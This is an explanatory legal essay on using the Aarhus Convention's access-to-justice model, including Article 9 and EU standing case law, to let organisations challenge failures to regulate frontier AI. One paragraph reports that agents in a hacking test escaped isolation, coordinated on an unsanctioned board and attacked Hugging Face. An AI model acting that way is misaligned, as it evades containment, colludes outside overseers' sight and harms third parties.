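# The Aarhus Convention as a model for giving civil society standing to challenge failures to regulate frontier AI

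## The Aarhus Convention and the question of who may sue

The Aarhus Convention is a treaty on the public's rights in environmental matters. Governments adopted it in Aarhus, Denmark, on 25 June 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional UN body whose members range from North America to Central Asia. It entered into force on 30 October 2001, according to the official treaty record, the United Nations' *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-making*. States that join promise the public access to environmental information, a part in environmental decisions, and a way to have a court or similar body check whether authorities and companies have followed environmental law. The last promise is the unusual one because it extends to organisations that have suffered no harm themselves.

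Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a problem much like the one the Convention's drafters faced. If a government fails to regulate it, the whole population carries the risk, but it is hard to find anyone in particular whom a court would agree to hear. Whether a right modelled on the Convention's could let civil society organisations challenge that failure in court depends first on the ordinary law about who may sue.

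### Standing, and harm that everyone shares

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular case before a particular court. A claimant who lacks it loses even if the government plainly broke the law. If a council neglects a storm drain, for example, a householder whose cellar floods can sue, but someone in the next town who only read about the flood cannot.

Courts have decent reasons for limiting who may sue. A person who has been harmed has the evidence and something to lose, so she will argue the case properly. A court that heard everybody with a grievance would have less time for people with injuries, and would end up settling policy disputes that voters and parliaments should decide. The wording of the test varies between legal systems. Some require a "sufficient interest", others the impairment of a right, and EU law requires most private claimants who challenge an EU act directly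 to show that it is of individual concern to them. When harm falls on an identifiable person, any of these tests will usually allow that person to sue.

Standing rules that require claimants to show special harm can exclude everyone when the harm is widespread. Pánovics (2016), in *The Aarhus Convention Model*, describes environmental interests as to a large extent "collective, diffuse and fragmented". Nobody owns biodiversity, for example. If a ministry lets a species die out or an aquifer become polluted, thousands of people lose something, but such a rule bars them all because they suffer the same loss. Climate cases in the EU have met this obstacle. According to European Law Blog's *KlimaSeniorinnen knocking at the CJEU's door*, individuals have so far failed in their direct actions against EU climate acts because the Court of Justice reads the requirement of individual concern strictly.

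The cost of litigation also discourages people from suing over widely shared harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pollutant costs each of ten million people £20 and that a lawsuit costs £50,000. The total damage is £200 million, but no sensible person would spend £50,000 to recover £20. An association could pool people's resources, but under the traditional rule it lacks standing because the pollution hasn't harmed the association itself.

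Frontier AI also makes it hard to sue in time to prevent harm. A government that lets developers release models without testing them slightly raises everyone's risk of harm, perhaps from a cyberattack or a weapon that a model helped someone build, but nobody can identify the eventual victims in advance. Once they have been harmed, the victims may well have standing, but by then they can only seek compensation, and it is too late for preventive rules.

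### Actio popularis, victim status and positive obligations

One remedy is to drop the requirement of personal harm. This allows an *actio popularis*, a claim brought purely in the general interest by someone who does not have to show any effect on themselves or on those they represent. If a city unlawfully sells a public park, for example, an actio popularis would let any resident ask a court to cancel the sale, even one who has never visited the park. Mikosa (2018), in *Implementation of the Aarhus Convention through Actio Popularis*, treats the actio popularis as the broadest approach to standing under the Convention.

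States need not go that far to comply. The Convention lets them set criteria for who may sue, and its definition of "the public concerned" in Article 2(5) takes a middle course. The term covers people who are affected or likely to be affected by an environmental decision, or who have an interest in it. Non-governmental organisations that promote environmental protection and meet any requirements of national law automatically count as having an interest. This legal fiction is useful because a birdwatching society, for example, does not have to claim that a motorway will injure it. From here on, "recognised organisation" means an organisation that meets the legal conditions for suing in the public interest.

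The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, starts from a narrower rule. Under Article 34 of that convention, an applicant must be a victim, meaning someone affected by the violation. A prisoner in an overcrowded cell can therefore complain about the overcrowding, but a prison reformer who has only read the inspection reports cannot complain on her own behalf, however much she knows about prisons.

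Standing and victim status determine who may complain. A positive obligation is a duty on the state under human rights law to act to protect people, not merely to refrain from harming them. For example, if the police know that a man has credibly threatened to kill his former wife, the state must take reasonable steps to protect her. A claimant who wants to challenge a government's inaction needs a duty of this sort, or a statute, as well as a right to be heard. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a 2024 judgment against Switzerland on climate change, the Strasbourg court found a positive obligation and also heard an association that was not itself a victim.

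### What the Convention guarantees

The Convention grew out of non-binding texts. Principle 10 of the 1992 Rio Declaration brought together information, participation and access to justice, and in October 1995 European environment ministers endorsed guidelines on the subject in Sofia. According to UNECE's implementation guide, *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), a UNECE committee set up a working group in January 1996 to turn the guidelines into law. Ten negotiating sessions followed between June 1996 and March 1998, chaired by Willem Kakebeeke of the Netherlands. Environmental groups, the most likely users of the new rights, helped draft them. Their participation was on an unprecedented scale, and some formed a coalition specifically for the talks.

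The treaty deals first with information. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2019) entitles anyone to ask an authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority normally has a month to answer. It may refuse on listed grounds, including public security and commercial confidentiality, but it must read those grounds narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. It must also provide some information without being asked. For example, when a threat to health or the environment is imminent, it must immediately give those at risk any information it holds that could help them protect themselves.

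The duties on participation vary in strength. For listed activities such as oil refineries and nuclear power stations, the public may comment before the decision, and the authority must take due account of the outcome. For general regulations, states need only "strive to promote" effective participation. Article 9, on access to justice, supports the other two parts and gives the public a way to enforce environmental law directly. In practice, the three parts work in sequence. For example, a residents' group might ask for the file on a proposed refinery, find that the authority skipped part of the assessment, and object during the consultation. If the authority grants the permit anyway, the group can challenge it in court, using the file as evidence. Without the file, the court challenge would be much harder, which matters for AI because developers hold most of the evidence.

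These are all procedural rights. Article 1 mentions the right of every person "of present and future generations" to live in an adequate environment, but only as the aim that the procedures serve. When the United Kingdom ratified the Convention in 2005, it declared that it regarded this right as an aspiration and that it was legally committed only to information, participation and access to justice. An organisation that wants to challenge pollution itself must therefore rely on a rule in another law, usually national environmental law. Similarly, if a convention on AI copied Aarhus without adding substantive rules, organisations could sue but would still have to find a rule on AI that someone had broken.

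The Convention sets minimum rights, and parties may give the public more. It also forbids parties to discriminate by nationality or, for an organisation, by where it has its seat.

### Who has joined, and who has not

The Convention's 48 parties are 47 states and the European Union. This count matches both the list in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-making*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, and the dates given by InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties. The European Commission confirms that all 27 EU member states are parties. The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and most of the Caucasus and Central Asia are also parties. Guinea-Bissau, the only party from outside the UNECE region, joined in 2023, and Uzbekistan joined in 2025. Liechtenstein and Monaco signed in 1998 but never ratified.

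The United States, Canada, Russia and China are not parties. The first three are members of UNECE and could accede without anyone's permission, while China, as a UN member from outside the region, would need the approval of the existing parties. These absences matter more in AI than in most environmental fields because the companies that build the leading models are mainly American and Chinese. Under the rule against discrimination, an American organisation can rely on the Convention's rights in France, but a French organisation has no such rights against the US government.

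A party can also leave easily, by giving ninety days' notice after three years. Belarus gave notice on 26 July 2022 and was out by 24 October. The United Kingdom remains a party but an increasingly reluctant one. Carol Day, a lawyer, describes in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* how its government refused in November 2025 to endorse findings that it had breached the Convention. Environmental lawyers have since told the Guardian that ministry officials are discussing a move away from the Convention's requirements, according to UA.News' *UK considers limiting protection for environmental lawsuits*. The government replied that it complies and does not plan to remove costs protection for well-founded claims.

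### Three kinds of state inaction

"Failure to regulate" can mean several things, and a lawsuit's chances depend heavily on which one the claimant means.

A failure to enforce existing laws and rules is the easiest regulatory failure to challenge in court. Suppose a statute obliges AI developers to report serious incidents within a few days. A developer hides one, and the regulator learns of it from a whistleblower but does nothing. A judge can compare the regulator's conduct with the text of the statute. The regulator will probably answer that it has discretion over its priorities, and often it does, so the court must decide whether that discretion allows it to do nothing.

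A failure to implement occurs when the legislature has passed a law but the rules it requires have not been made. For example, an act might require every model above a certain capability level to undergo an outside audit, and require the ministry to set that level by 1 January. If the ministry misses the deadline, the audit duty exists in law but applies to nobody. A court can order the ministry to set the level, but will be reluctant to dictate what it should be. If the act only allows the ministry to set a level, and does not require it to, there may be no breach to challenge.

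A failure to legislate means that no adequate law exists. The United Kingdom is a possible example. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The absence of a bill is a legal failure, rather than a political choice that the committee dislikes, only if a higher norm obliged Parliament to act, such as a constitution, a treaty or a positive obligation under human rights law. Without such a norm, a judge who ordered a parliament to pass an act would be taking over the parliament's role.

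The Convention does not cover this last kind. Its definition of a "public authority" excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity, and its preamble only invites legislatures to apply its principles to their own work. Claimants have tried to get round this limit by presenting complaints about legislation as complaints about implementation. In a case the EU's General Court decided in 2026, two organisations, GLAN and CAN-Europe, tried to contest the EU's 2030 climate targets by challenging a Commission decision that implemented them. They lost, and European Law Blog explains that the court would examine only the Commission's reply to their request for review, so claims against the underlying legislation could not succeed. A civil society group that objected to the level of AI safety a parliament had chosen would face the same obstacle under a right copied from the EU's version.

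### Why frontier AI raises the question now

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

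The incident fits the old pattern of standing well. Like the flooded householder, Hugging Face can point to its own injury, and the ordinary law on damage and computer misuse gives it a starting point for a claim. An argument that a public authority should have required better containment before OpenAI ran such a test is different, because everyone who depends on the internet has an interest in that question and hardly anyone has a greater interest than others.

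Governments have so far relied partly on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no legal force. If a signatory skipped its audit, even an organisation with the widest possible standing could not win a case on the accord alone, because the company would have broken no law and no authority would have neglected a duty to enforce the accord.

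## How Article 9 of the Convention lets organisations go to court

Article 9 gives the public separate ways to contest refused information, unlawful permits and other breaches of environmental law. An organisation has to pick the right one, because they differ in who may sue and over what. The definitions in Article 2 largely determine both.

Lawyers interpret the text using UNECE's implementation guide, which comments on the treaty article by article, and the case law of the Compliance Committee, an independent body that examines complaints that a party is breaching the Convention. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the committee's main findings. The committee's reading is safer to rely on than the guide's, because the guide is not binding and the committee has declined to treat it as authoritative.

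### The public and the public concerned

Article 2(4) defines "the public" as one or more natural or legal persons (human beings, and bodies such as companies or registered charities). It also includes their associations and groups where national law or practice allows, so a village campaign that never registered as a legal body can qualify. UNECE reads this definition as an "any person" principle. Where the Convention gives a right to "the public" without conditions, nobody has to show that a decision affects them.

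"The public concerned" in Article 2(5) is narrower than "the public", but it includes people who only have an interest in a decision. Some continental legal systems give full procedural rights to people with a legal interest, which a statute protects, but not to people with only a factual interest, such as a walker's attachment to a wood. According to UNECE, the Convention covers both kinds of interest.

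The number of people concerned depends on the activity. According to the guide, it is in the thousands for a pipeline and up to several hundred thousand, in several countries, for a nuclear power station. In a case against the United Kingdom, which Schneider and Andrusevych include, the Compliance Committee found that authorities should take even a small risk of serious events into account when they decide who is concerned. A similar reading would help claimants in frontier AI cases, because some feared accidents may be unlikely but could affect almost anyone.

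The Convention deems qualifying organisations to have an interest, so a judge does not have to assess that interest, and any dispute is about whether the organisation qualifies. It must promote environmental protection, which it can show through its charter, by-laws or activities. This condition is easy to satisfy. UNECE, for example, would accept an organisation that works for people with health concerns about water-borne diseases. The organisation must also meet "any requirements under national law", a condition that gives states more discretion.

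### What states may require of organisations

Other provisions limit the conditions a government can set under that phrase. Article 3(4) obliges each party to give environmental associations appropriate recognition, and Article 9(2) refers to the objective of wide access to justice. The Compliance Committee derived a test from these provisions and applied it to Germany. A state must define its requirements clearly, must not exclude organisations unreasonably, and must not burden them excessively. The state must also prove that it has met the test.

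Germany failed to comply with the Convention. Schneider and Andrusevych record that its law denied standing to every organisation that did not offer open membership with full voting rights. A foundation run by a board, with thousands of donors but no voting members, could not have sued under such a rule, whatever its expertise.

Sweden lost a similar argument at the EU's Court of Justice. Its law let an association appeal against development permits only if it had at least 2,000 members. The court accepted that a minimum membership might help show that an association exists and is active. But only two associations in the country met Sweden's threshold, according to UNECE. The government suggested, in effect, that local groups could ask one of the two to appeal for them. The court replied that the large associations might not care about a small project and would probably receive more requests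 than they could handle.

States can still set milder conditions. Germany may require an organisation to assert that a decision affects the aims in its by-laws, partly because the organisation can rewrite its by-laws. According to *A broad access*, a government page by FPS Public Health, Belgium requires an association to have pursued its social aim continuously and effectively, and its lawsuit must relate to that aim and serve only a collective interest.

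Requiring an organisation to have been active in the country for several years is more doubtful. UNECE warns that this may discriminate against foreign organisations, and may exclude too many where the state has only recently allowed such organisations to form. A long waiting period would also exclude many civil society organisations working on AI, because the field is young.

### Article 9(1): refused information

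Anyone who has asked an authority for environmental information may bring a challenge under Article 9(1) if they consider that the authority ignored the request, wrongly refused some or all of it, or answered it inadequately. They do not have to show an interest in the information, because they did not need one to request it.

An applicant can argue that the authority broke the Convention's rules on information, for example by missing its deadline or applying the exception for commercial confidentiality too broadly. A court or another independent and impartial body must hear the complaint. If the state chooses a court, it must also offer a faster procedure that costs little or nothing. In the Netherlands, the applicant first files an objection with the authority that refused, and can then go to court. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner rules on complaints.

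A final decision under Article 9(1) binds the authority. UNECE gives an example from Moldova, where an organisation won a court order for copies of land rental contracts but the authority did not fully carry it out. The Compliance Committee found that this breached Article 9(1).

Although this provision will not force a regulator to regulate, organisations can use it to obtain evidence for another claim, such as a memo showing how long officials had known about a breach.

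### Article 9(2): permits

Article 9(2) lets members of the public concerned go to court only if they have a sufficient interest or, in states whose administrative law requires it, claim that a right has been impaired. The two tests accommodate different legal traditions. Under the second, an organisation would normally lack standing, since a birdwatching society, for example, has no personal right to the birds. Article 9(2) therefore extends the legal fiction in Article 2(5) by treating a qualifying organisation as having both a sufficient interest and rights that can be impaired.

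The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trianel*, a German case about the EU directive on environmental impact assessment, that environmental organisations must be able to rely on rules that protect only the general public. Otherwise the organisations would have had rights in theory but nothing to argue in court.

Individuals depend more on national law for standing, though not entirely. Schneider and Andrusevych cite findings that distance from a project cannot be the only test of standing, and that limiting standing to property owners, which excludes tenants, may be too narrow.

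Organisations can challenge any decision, act or omission under Article 6, which governs public participation in permits. Article 6 covers the activities listed in an annex and any others that the state determines may have a significant effect on the environment. A state may exempt projects that serve national defence, case by case, if it considers that participation would harm their purpose. An AI treaty with the same exemption could exclude some of the most important cases, because governments also want advanced models for defence.

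Claimants may challenge both procedural and substantive legality. For example, they may argue that an authority held its public hearing too late, which is a procedural breach, or that it set permit conditions below the applicable technical standard, which is a substantive one. The Compliance Committee noted in a case against France that the Convention itself does not address the criteria for approving an activity, such as the level of technology or the effects on health.

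A state may require claimants to try administrative appeals before suing, but it may not make taking part in the consultation a general condition for going to court. Still, the committee has warned that organisations could undermine the Convention's objectives if they routinely skipped consultations and then sued.

Article 9(2) gives organisations their most secure standing in court, but only where a permit procedure exists or should have taken place. If a country required no permit to train or release an AI model, organisations would have no decision to challenge under a provision copied from Article 9(2).

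### Article 9(3): breaches of environmental law

Article 9(3) has no such limit. It obliges each party to give members of the public access to administrative or judicial procedures to challenge acts and omissions, by private persons or public authorities, that contravene national law relating to the environment (text published by the UK government in its Treaty Series, 2005).

The Compliance Committee has read almost every part of that description broadly. A law "relating to the environment" need not have "environment" in its title. Tax, transport, planning and maritime laws can qualify, as can rules on trade in endangered species. For EU member states, national law includes the EU law that applies there. The committee also found the EU's review procedure too narrow because it covered only acts adopted under environmental law. An authority can also break environmental law while acting under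 another policy.

Claimants do not have to wait for damage. In a case about Polish forest management plans, the committee rejected the argument that a civil claim over environmental damage was an adequate substitute for challenging the plan. Schneider and Andrusevych summarise the finding as meaning that Article 9(3) is not limited to breaches that have caused harm or are about to. This may be the article's most valuable feature for AI, because claimants could challenge a regulator's failure to apply a testing rule before a model had hurt anybody.

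Article 9(3) is weak on who may sue. It opens the procedures only to members of the public who meet "the criteria, if any, laid down in" a party's national law. It does not repeat the deeming rule from Article 9(2), so an environmental organisation does not automatically have standing, and it does not mention wide access to justice. A party can also comply by providing an administrative procedure instead of a court.

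In a case against Belgium, the Compliance Committee said that states may not set criteria so strict that they bar all or almost all environmental organisations from going to court. Access should be "the presumption, not the exception". This limit is loose. UNECE explains that in a case about the culling of birds in Denmark, the committee looked at whether Danish law shut out the public in general, and found no breach. A state can therefore turn away one claimant without violating the Convention, provided that others could have sued.

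States cannot satisfy the duty just by letting people complain to an authority. The United Kingdom argued that people affected by a nuisance such as smoke or noise could report it to the regulator and then go to an ombudsman. The committee replied that a right to ask an authority to act is not a "challenge", especially if the authority can choose whether to act. Claimants must be able to take an active part in a review of legality.

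The EU has never filled the gap with general legislation for its member states. *Environmental Rights Report* (Ritter, Tenhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes a directive, proposed by the Commission in 2003, that would have presumed the standing of environmental organisations under Article 9(3) as well. Member states could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2014. Restrictive national rules on standing have often limited the public's use of Article 9(3).

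### Why parliaments fall outside

Article 9(3) applies to "public authorities", which Article 2(2) defines to include government at every level and private bodies that perform public administrative functions under national law. If a statute gave a private institute the job of inspecting factories, for example, the institute would be a public authority when it inspected them. The definition excludes bodies or institutions "acting in a judicial or legislative capacity".

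UNECE explains that legislatures and courts are excluded because voters can hold elected lawmakers to account, at least in theory, and judges must apply the law without regard to public opinion. The exclusion applies only when a body is acting in a legislative or judicial capacity. A parliament that authorises a particular construction project is therefore acting as a public authority, according to findings against the United Kingdom. In a Slovak case, the Compliance Committee applied the same logic to governments. A ministry preparing a bill remains a public authority until it submits the draft to the body that will adopt it. Until then the public can, for instance, request environmental information about the draft, subject to the usual exceptions.

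Regulations made by ministries are the harder case because they are general rules, much like statutes. A government might therefore argue that it acts in a legislative capacity when it makes them or fails to make them, and the guide accepts that executive bodies sometimes perform legislative functions. But Article 8 deals expressly with public authorities preparing "executive regulations", which suggests that the drafters did not regard this work as legislative. The committee has also treated the adoption of Polish air quality programmes as an act of a public authority. On this reading, a ministry's failure to issue rules by a statutory deadline is an omission under Article 9(3).

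Leaving the exclusion for lawmaking out of an AI treaty would achieve little on its own, because a parliament's failure to legislate is unlawful only if a higher law required it to act.

The table applies each route to the three kinds of inaction. It assumes that the organisation has standing.

| Route | Failure to enforce | Failure to implement | Failure to legislate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(1), refused information | Only a failure to handle a request properly | No | No |
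| Article 9(2), permits | Yes, if the authority breaks the law in a permit procedure under Article 6 | Only indirectly, if the missing rules make a permit unlawful | No |
| Article 9(3), breaches of environmental law | Yes | Yes, if national law obliges the authority to make the rules | No |

### An unlawful discharge, step by step

Suppose a tannery's permit allows its wastewater to contain 1 milligram of chromium per litre. For a year, the tannery's own reports to the environment agency have shown 4 milligrams. The water act requires the agency to order compliance whenever an operator exceeds its limit, but the agency has done nothing. A small river trust hears about dead fish and suspects the tannery.

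The trust first asks the agency for the reports, and does not have to give a reason. The tannery objects that the reports contain trade secrets, but Article 4 requires disclosure of information on emissions that is relevant for protecting the environment, even where commercial confidentiality would otherwise apply. If the agency refuses or fails to answer, the trust can challenge this under Article 9(1).

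Once the trust has the reports, it looks for a way to challenge the discharge. It turns to Article 9(3) because it objects to what happened after the permit was granted. Article 9(2) would not help because it covers the decision to grant the permit, which the trust does not dispute.

The trust is a legal person and so counts as a member of the public, but whether it may sue depends on national criteria. It has existed for six years to protect rivers, so it would qualify under a law that requires two years' existence and an environmental purpose. If the law instead allows only people who own land beside the river to sue, the trust would have to argue that this criterion breaches the Convention by barring almost all environmental organisations. Whether a national judge would act on that argument depends on the country.

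The remaining elements are easier to establish. The agency is part of the government and is not legislating. Ignoring the reports is an omission, and the water act is plainly a law relating to the environment. On the merits, the judge compares 4 milligrams with 1, and the agency's silence with its duty to issue an order. The Convention entitles the trust to a proper review of the alleged breach but does not guarantee that it will win.

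The result could change if the water act said that the agency "may" order compliance, because the agency would argue that it had discretion and had broken no law. The trust might then do better to sue the tannery, since Article 9(3) also covers private persons and the permit limit leaves the tannery no discretion. In a very similar example, UNECE describes two ways to challenge an operator that exceeds its wastewater limits: a lawsuit seeking a court order to stop the discharge, or an administrative procedure in which the claimant has the status of a party.

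Suppose the act required the ministry to set a chromium limit by 1 January and the ministry never did. The tannery may have broken no rule, but the trust can still challenge the ministry for missing the deadline. If parliament had never passed a water act and no other law restricted the discharge, the trust could obtain and publish the reports, but Article 9 would give it no way to stop the pollution.

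## How European courts applied the right and where it stops

Inside the EU, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg largely determines whether a river trust can sue despite a national rule that only landowners may do so. Because the EU is a party to the Convention, the court interprets Article 9 for judges in every member state, and it has told them to grant environmental organisations standing. Organisations that challenge the EU's own institutions have had much less success, especially when their real target was legislation.

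### The Slovak brown bear

The leading case began in Slovakia, where an environmental organisation wanted to take part in official proceedings on exemptions from the EU Habitats Directive's protection of bears. The environment ministry refused to treat it as a party, so the organisation sued, relying on Article 9(3). The Slovak Supreme Court paused the case to make a preliminary reference, which is a question to the Court of Justice about EU law. It asked whether the organisation could rely on Article 9(3) directly.

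The court first had to decide whether it could interpret Article 9(3), since the EU had passed no law applying it to member states. Advocate General Sharpston, who gave the court an independent opinion, concluded that the provision therefore remained the states' responsibility. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a study of how the EU has received the Convention, the court disagreed because EU law protected the bears and a provision that applies in both national and EU settings needs a uniform interpretation. Otherwise, each country's courts could have continued to interpret Article 9(3) differently.

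In 2011 the court ruled against the organisation on this question. It held that Article 9(3) lacks direct effect, meaning that a claimant cannot rely on it in court without an implementing law. The court reasoned that the provision gives access only to people who meet national criteria, and so leaves too much for national law to settle.

The court then gave the organisation much of what it wanted on a different basis, the EU principle of effectiveness. Under this principle, states may not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise rights that come from EU law. National judges must therefore interpret their procedural rules, as far as possible, in line with the aims of Article 9(3), so that environmental organisations can challenge decisions that may breach EU environmental law.

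How much this helps depends on the wording of the national rule. If a statute gives standing to "persons with a legal interest", a judge can interpret that phrase to include a charity's interest in bears. A judge cannot reasonably include the charity if the statute gives standing only to people who own land within 500 metres, and the court's ruling did not require judges to contradict the text of a statute.

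### Protect and the Charter

The court considered the second kind of rule in 2017. An Austrian organisation called Protect objected to a permit for a ski resort's snow-making plant, but Austrian water law did not give environmental organisations party status. An Austrian court asked whether such an organisation could still contest a permit that might breach the EU's Water Framework Directive, which requires states to prevent their waters from deteriorating.

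The Court of Justice relied on Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and the court held that they do so when they set procedural rules on matters covered by Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention. Together, the two articles prevent a state from setting criteria so strict that environmental organisations cannot contest breaches of EU environmental law.

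A national judge must still try to interpret the rule generously. If that fails, she must disapply it, which means deciding the case as if the rule did not exist. She must do this without waiting for parliament to amend the rule. In the example above, the charity could then sue despite the 500-metre rule.

In 2022, in a case about car software, the court explained that this duty to disapply comes from Article 47 of the Charter, which has direct effect. Article 9(3) of the Convention has no direct effect, so the Convention alone would not have been enough. A judge in Georgia, for example, which is a party to the Convention but not an EU member, has no Article 47 to apply. A new AI convention with the same wording as Article 9(3) would probably depend on the Charter in the same way, and would help most where the EU had already legislated on AI.

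### The Plaumann test

An organisation that objects to an EU institution's act can in theory sue the institution directly in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. But unless the act is addressed to the organisation, Article 263(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union normally requires the organisation to show individual concern.

The strict reading of "individual concern" goes back to a 1963 ruling against Plaumann, a German importer of clementines. The Commission had refused to let Germany lower the duty on the fruit, and Plaumann asked the court to annul the refusal. The court held that an act concerns a person individually only if it affects her because of some attribute or circumstance that distinguishes her from everyone else, much as if it had been addressed to her. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone can go into the business of importing clementines.

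EU judges now often ask whether the claimant belongs to a closed group whose members were identifiable when the institution adopted the act. For example, if six companies had already applied for a licence when the Commission changed the rules for pending applications, those six might qualify. People who breathe polluted air almost never qualify, because the group is open and includes nearly everybody. An organisation that speaks for them normally fails for the same reason.

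A group of claimants failed the test in *Carvalho*, also known as the People's Climate Case. They challenged three EU climate laws, arguing that the EU's target at the time, a 40% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, was too weak and threatened their fundamental rights. The court rejected the case because the claimants had not shown that EU climate policy affected them individually, according to CAN Europe, a network of climate organisations.

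Organisations have argued that the Convention requires a looser test. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because the Convention ranks below the EU's founding treaties and so cannot change what Article 263(4) means. It added that, in any case, Article 9(3) allows parties to set criteria for access to the courts, and the Plaumann test is such a criterion.

The second answer is hard to reconcile with *Protect*, in which the court refused to let Austria rely on its own criteria to exclude environmental organisations. The first is stronger, since no court can rewrite the treaty that created it. But the treaty does not define "individual concern", and the court itself came up with the strict definition. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* criticises the result as a double standard because Article 47 of the Charter binds the EU as well as its member states. It also suggests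 that the court avoided basing the states' duties on the Convention because doing so would have put it under pressure to meet the same standard.

Two of the court's Advocates General have called for change. Bobek argued that the EU courts should have to do what they require of national courts. More recently, Emiliou proposed that people should be able to join the closed group after the institution has adopted the act, and that the courts should treat economic and non-economic interests alike. It is unclear whether the court will follow him.

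### The Compliance Committee's finding against the EU

The Plaumann test also led to a long dispute with the Compliance Committee, in case ACCC/C/2008/32. In 2011 the committee warned that the EU would breach the Convention if its courts kept to their approach and administrative review did not make up for it. In March 2017 it found the EU in breach of Articles 9(3) and 9(4), the latter of which requires adequate and effective remedies. Neither the EU treaty's rules on standing, nor the case law, nor the EU's review procedure had brought it into compliance.

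The Commission replied that it could not instruct judges how to read the treaty, so any improvement had to come through legislation and national courts. It also complained that the committee had undervalued preliminary references. Only the Court of Justice may declare an EU act invalid, so a national judge who thinks one may be unlawful has to refer the question to that court. If the Commission approves a pesticide ingredient for the whole EU, for example, an organisation cannot challenge the approval directly, but it might sue the national ministry that licenses a product containing the ingredient and ask the judge to refer the question of whether the approval is valid.

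This works only if there is a national measure to challenge and the judge agrees to refer the question, which the organisation can request but not require. If the Commission has failed to act, a national authority may have nothing to apply, leaving no national case to bring.

### Internal review

Regulation 1367/2006, known as the Aarhus Regulation, gives organisations another way into the EU courts. An organisation asks the institution that adopted an act to reconsider it. If the institution refuses, the organisation can challenge the refusal in the General Court. This avoids the Plaumann test because the refusal is addressed to the organisation.

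The original regulation covered only measures of individual scope adopted under environmental law, such as an authorisation for one company's product. In 2021, after the Compliance Committee's finding, the EU legislature extended it to non-legislative acts of general scope, such as a rule for a whole industry. The act must have legal and external effects and contain provisions that may contravene environmental law. That term now covers any EU legislation that contributes to the aims of EU environmental policy, including the protection of human health. Organisations can also request review when an institution fails to adopt an act it should have adopted.

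To qualify, an organisation must be an independent, non-profit legal person whose primary stated objective is environmental protection. It must have existed for more than two years, and the request must fall within its field. Since 29 April 2023, other members of the public have also been able to apply through a lawyer or a qualifying organisation. They must show either that the breach impairs their rights and affects them directly compared with the public at large, or that there is sufficient public interest and at least 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request, with at least 250 from each.

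A request must arrive within eight weeks of the act's adoption, notification or publication, whichever is latest, or, if the institution failed to act, within eight weeks of the date the act was due. A small organisation may have only those eight weeks to read a technical regulation, find an expert and write a legal argument. The institution must normally reply within 16 weeks of the end of the eight-week period, and within 22 weeks at the latest.

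The argument must also be substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the institution's assessment. If the case reaches court, the judges review complex scientific judgments only for manifest error. An organisation would probably lose if it argued that the Commission had preferred the weaker of two respectable studies, but would have a better chance if it could show that the Commission had ignored a study it was legally required to consider.

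As a rough measure of the reform's effect, requests in the European Commission's public register rose from roughly 4 a year to roughly 15. The register lists 54 requests over about fourteen years before the first one against an act adopted after the reform, a challenge to the renewal of the insecticide cypermethrin in November 2021. It lists 36 more, including that one, over a little more than two years.

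These figures measure demand only roughly, because the register stops in 2024 and campaigns inflate both totals. Ten of the 54 earlier requests were similar complaints about national energy and climate plans, and five of the 36 later ones challenged the same renewal of approval for the weedkiller glyphosate. More than half of the later requests concerned pesticides, which the Commission regulates largely through acts of general scope.

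### Climate targets set by the legislature

After *Carvalho* failed, CAN Europe joined the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), an Irish-based organisation that brings human rights and climate cases, to test whether internal review could be used to challenge the EU's climate targets. By then the legislature had raised the overall 2030 target to a 55% cut from 1990 levels. It had also set a target of 40% below 2005 levels for sectors such as buildings, transport, agriculture and waste, and left the Commission to calculate each country's annual emission limits for those sectors.

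The Commission adopted revised allocations on 28 June 2023, and the organisations requested a review on 23 August. They argued that the allocations were unlawful because the targets behind them were too weak to satisfy the Paris Agreement and the EU's own treaties. In their view, the EU should have aimed for a cut of 60% or even 65%. They also criticised the Commission's 2020 impact assessment, on which the 55% target was based, for neglecting the EU's fair share of global cuts, among other things. The Commission refused the request that December.

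On 2 September 2026 the General Court of the European Union dismissed the organisations' case in its *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, sitting with five Judges)* (2026). It found that their arguments challenged the targets, even though the request named only the allocations. A request for review goes to the institution that adopted an act because that institution can amend it. The Commission could not amend the targets, which the Parliament and the Council had set in law, and it would have encroached on the legislature's competence if it had calculated the allocations from stricter ones. The regulation also excludes institutions acting in a legislative capacity, and organisations cannot avoid that exclusion by addressing their complaint to the Commission.

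Suppose, using invented figures, that the legislation requires a country to cut its emissions in a straight line from 50 million tonnes to 30 million by 2030. An organisation could ask for a review on the ground that the Commission had used the wrong emissions data or skipped a required committee procedure, but it could not argue that the 2030 figure should be 20 million tonnes. Under a similar right for AI, an organisation could challenge the capability level above which a model needs an outside audit if a statute had left that level to the Commission, but not if the statute itself had fixed it.

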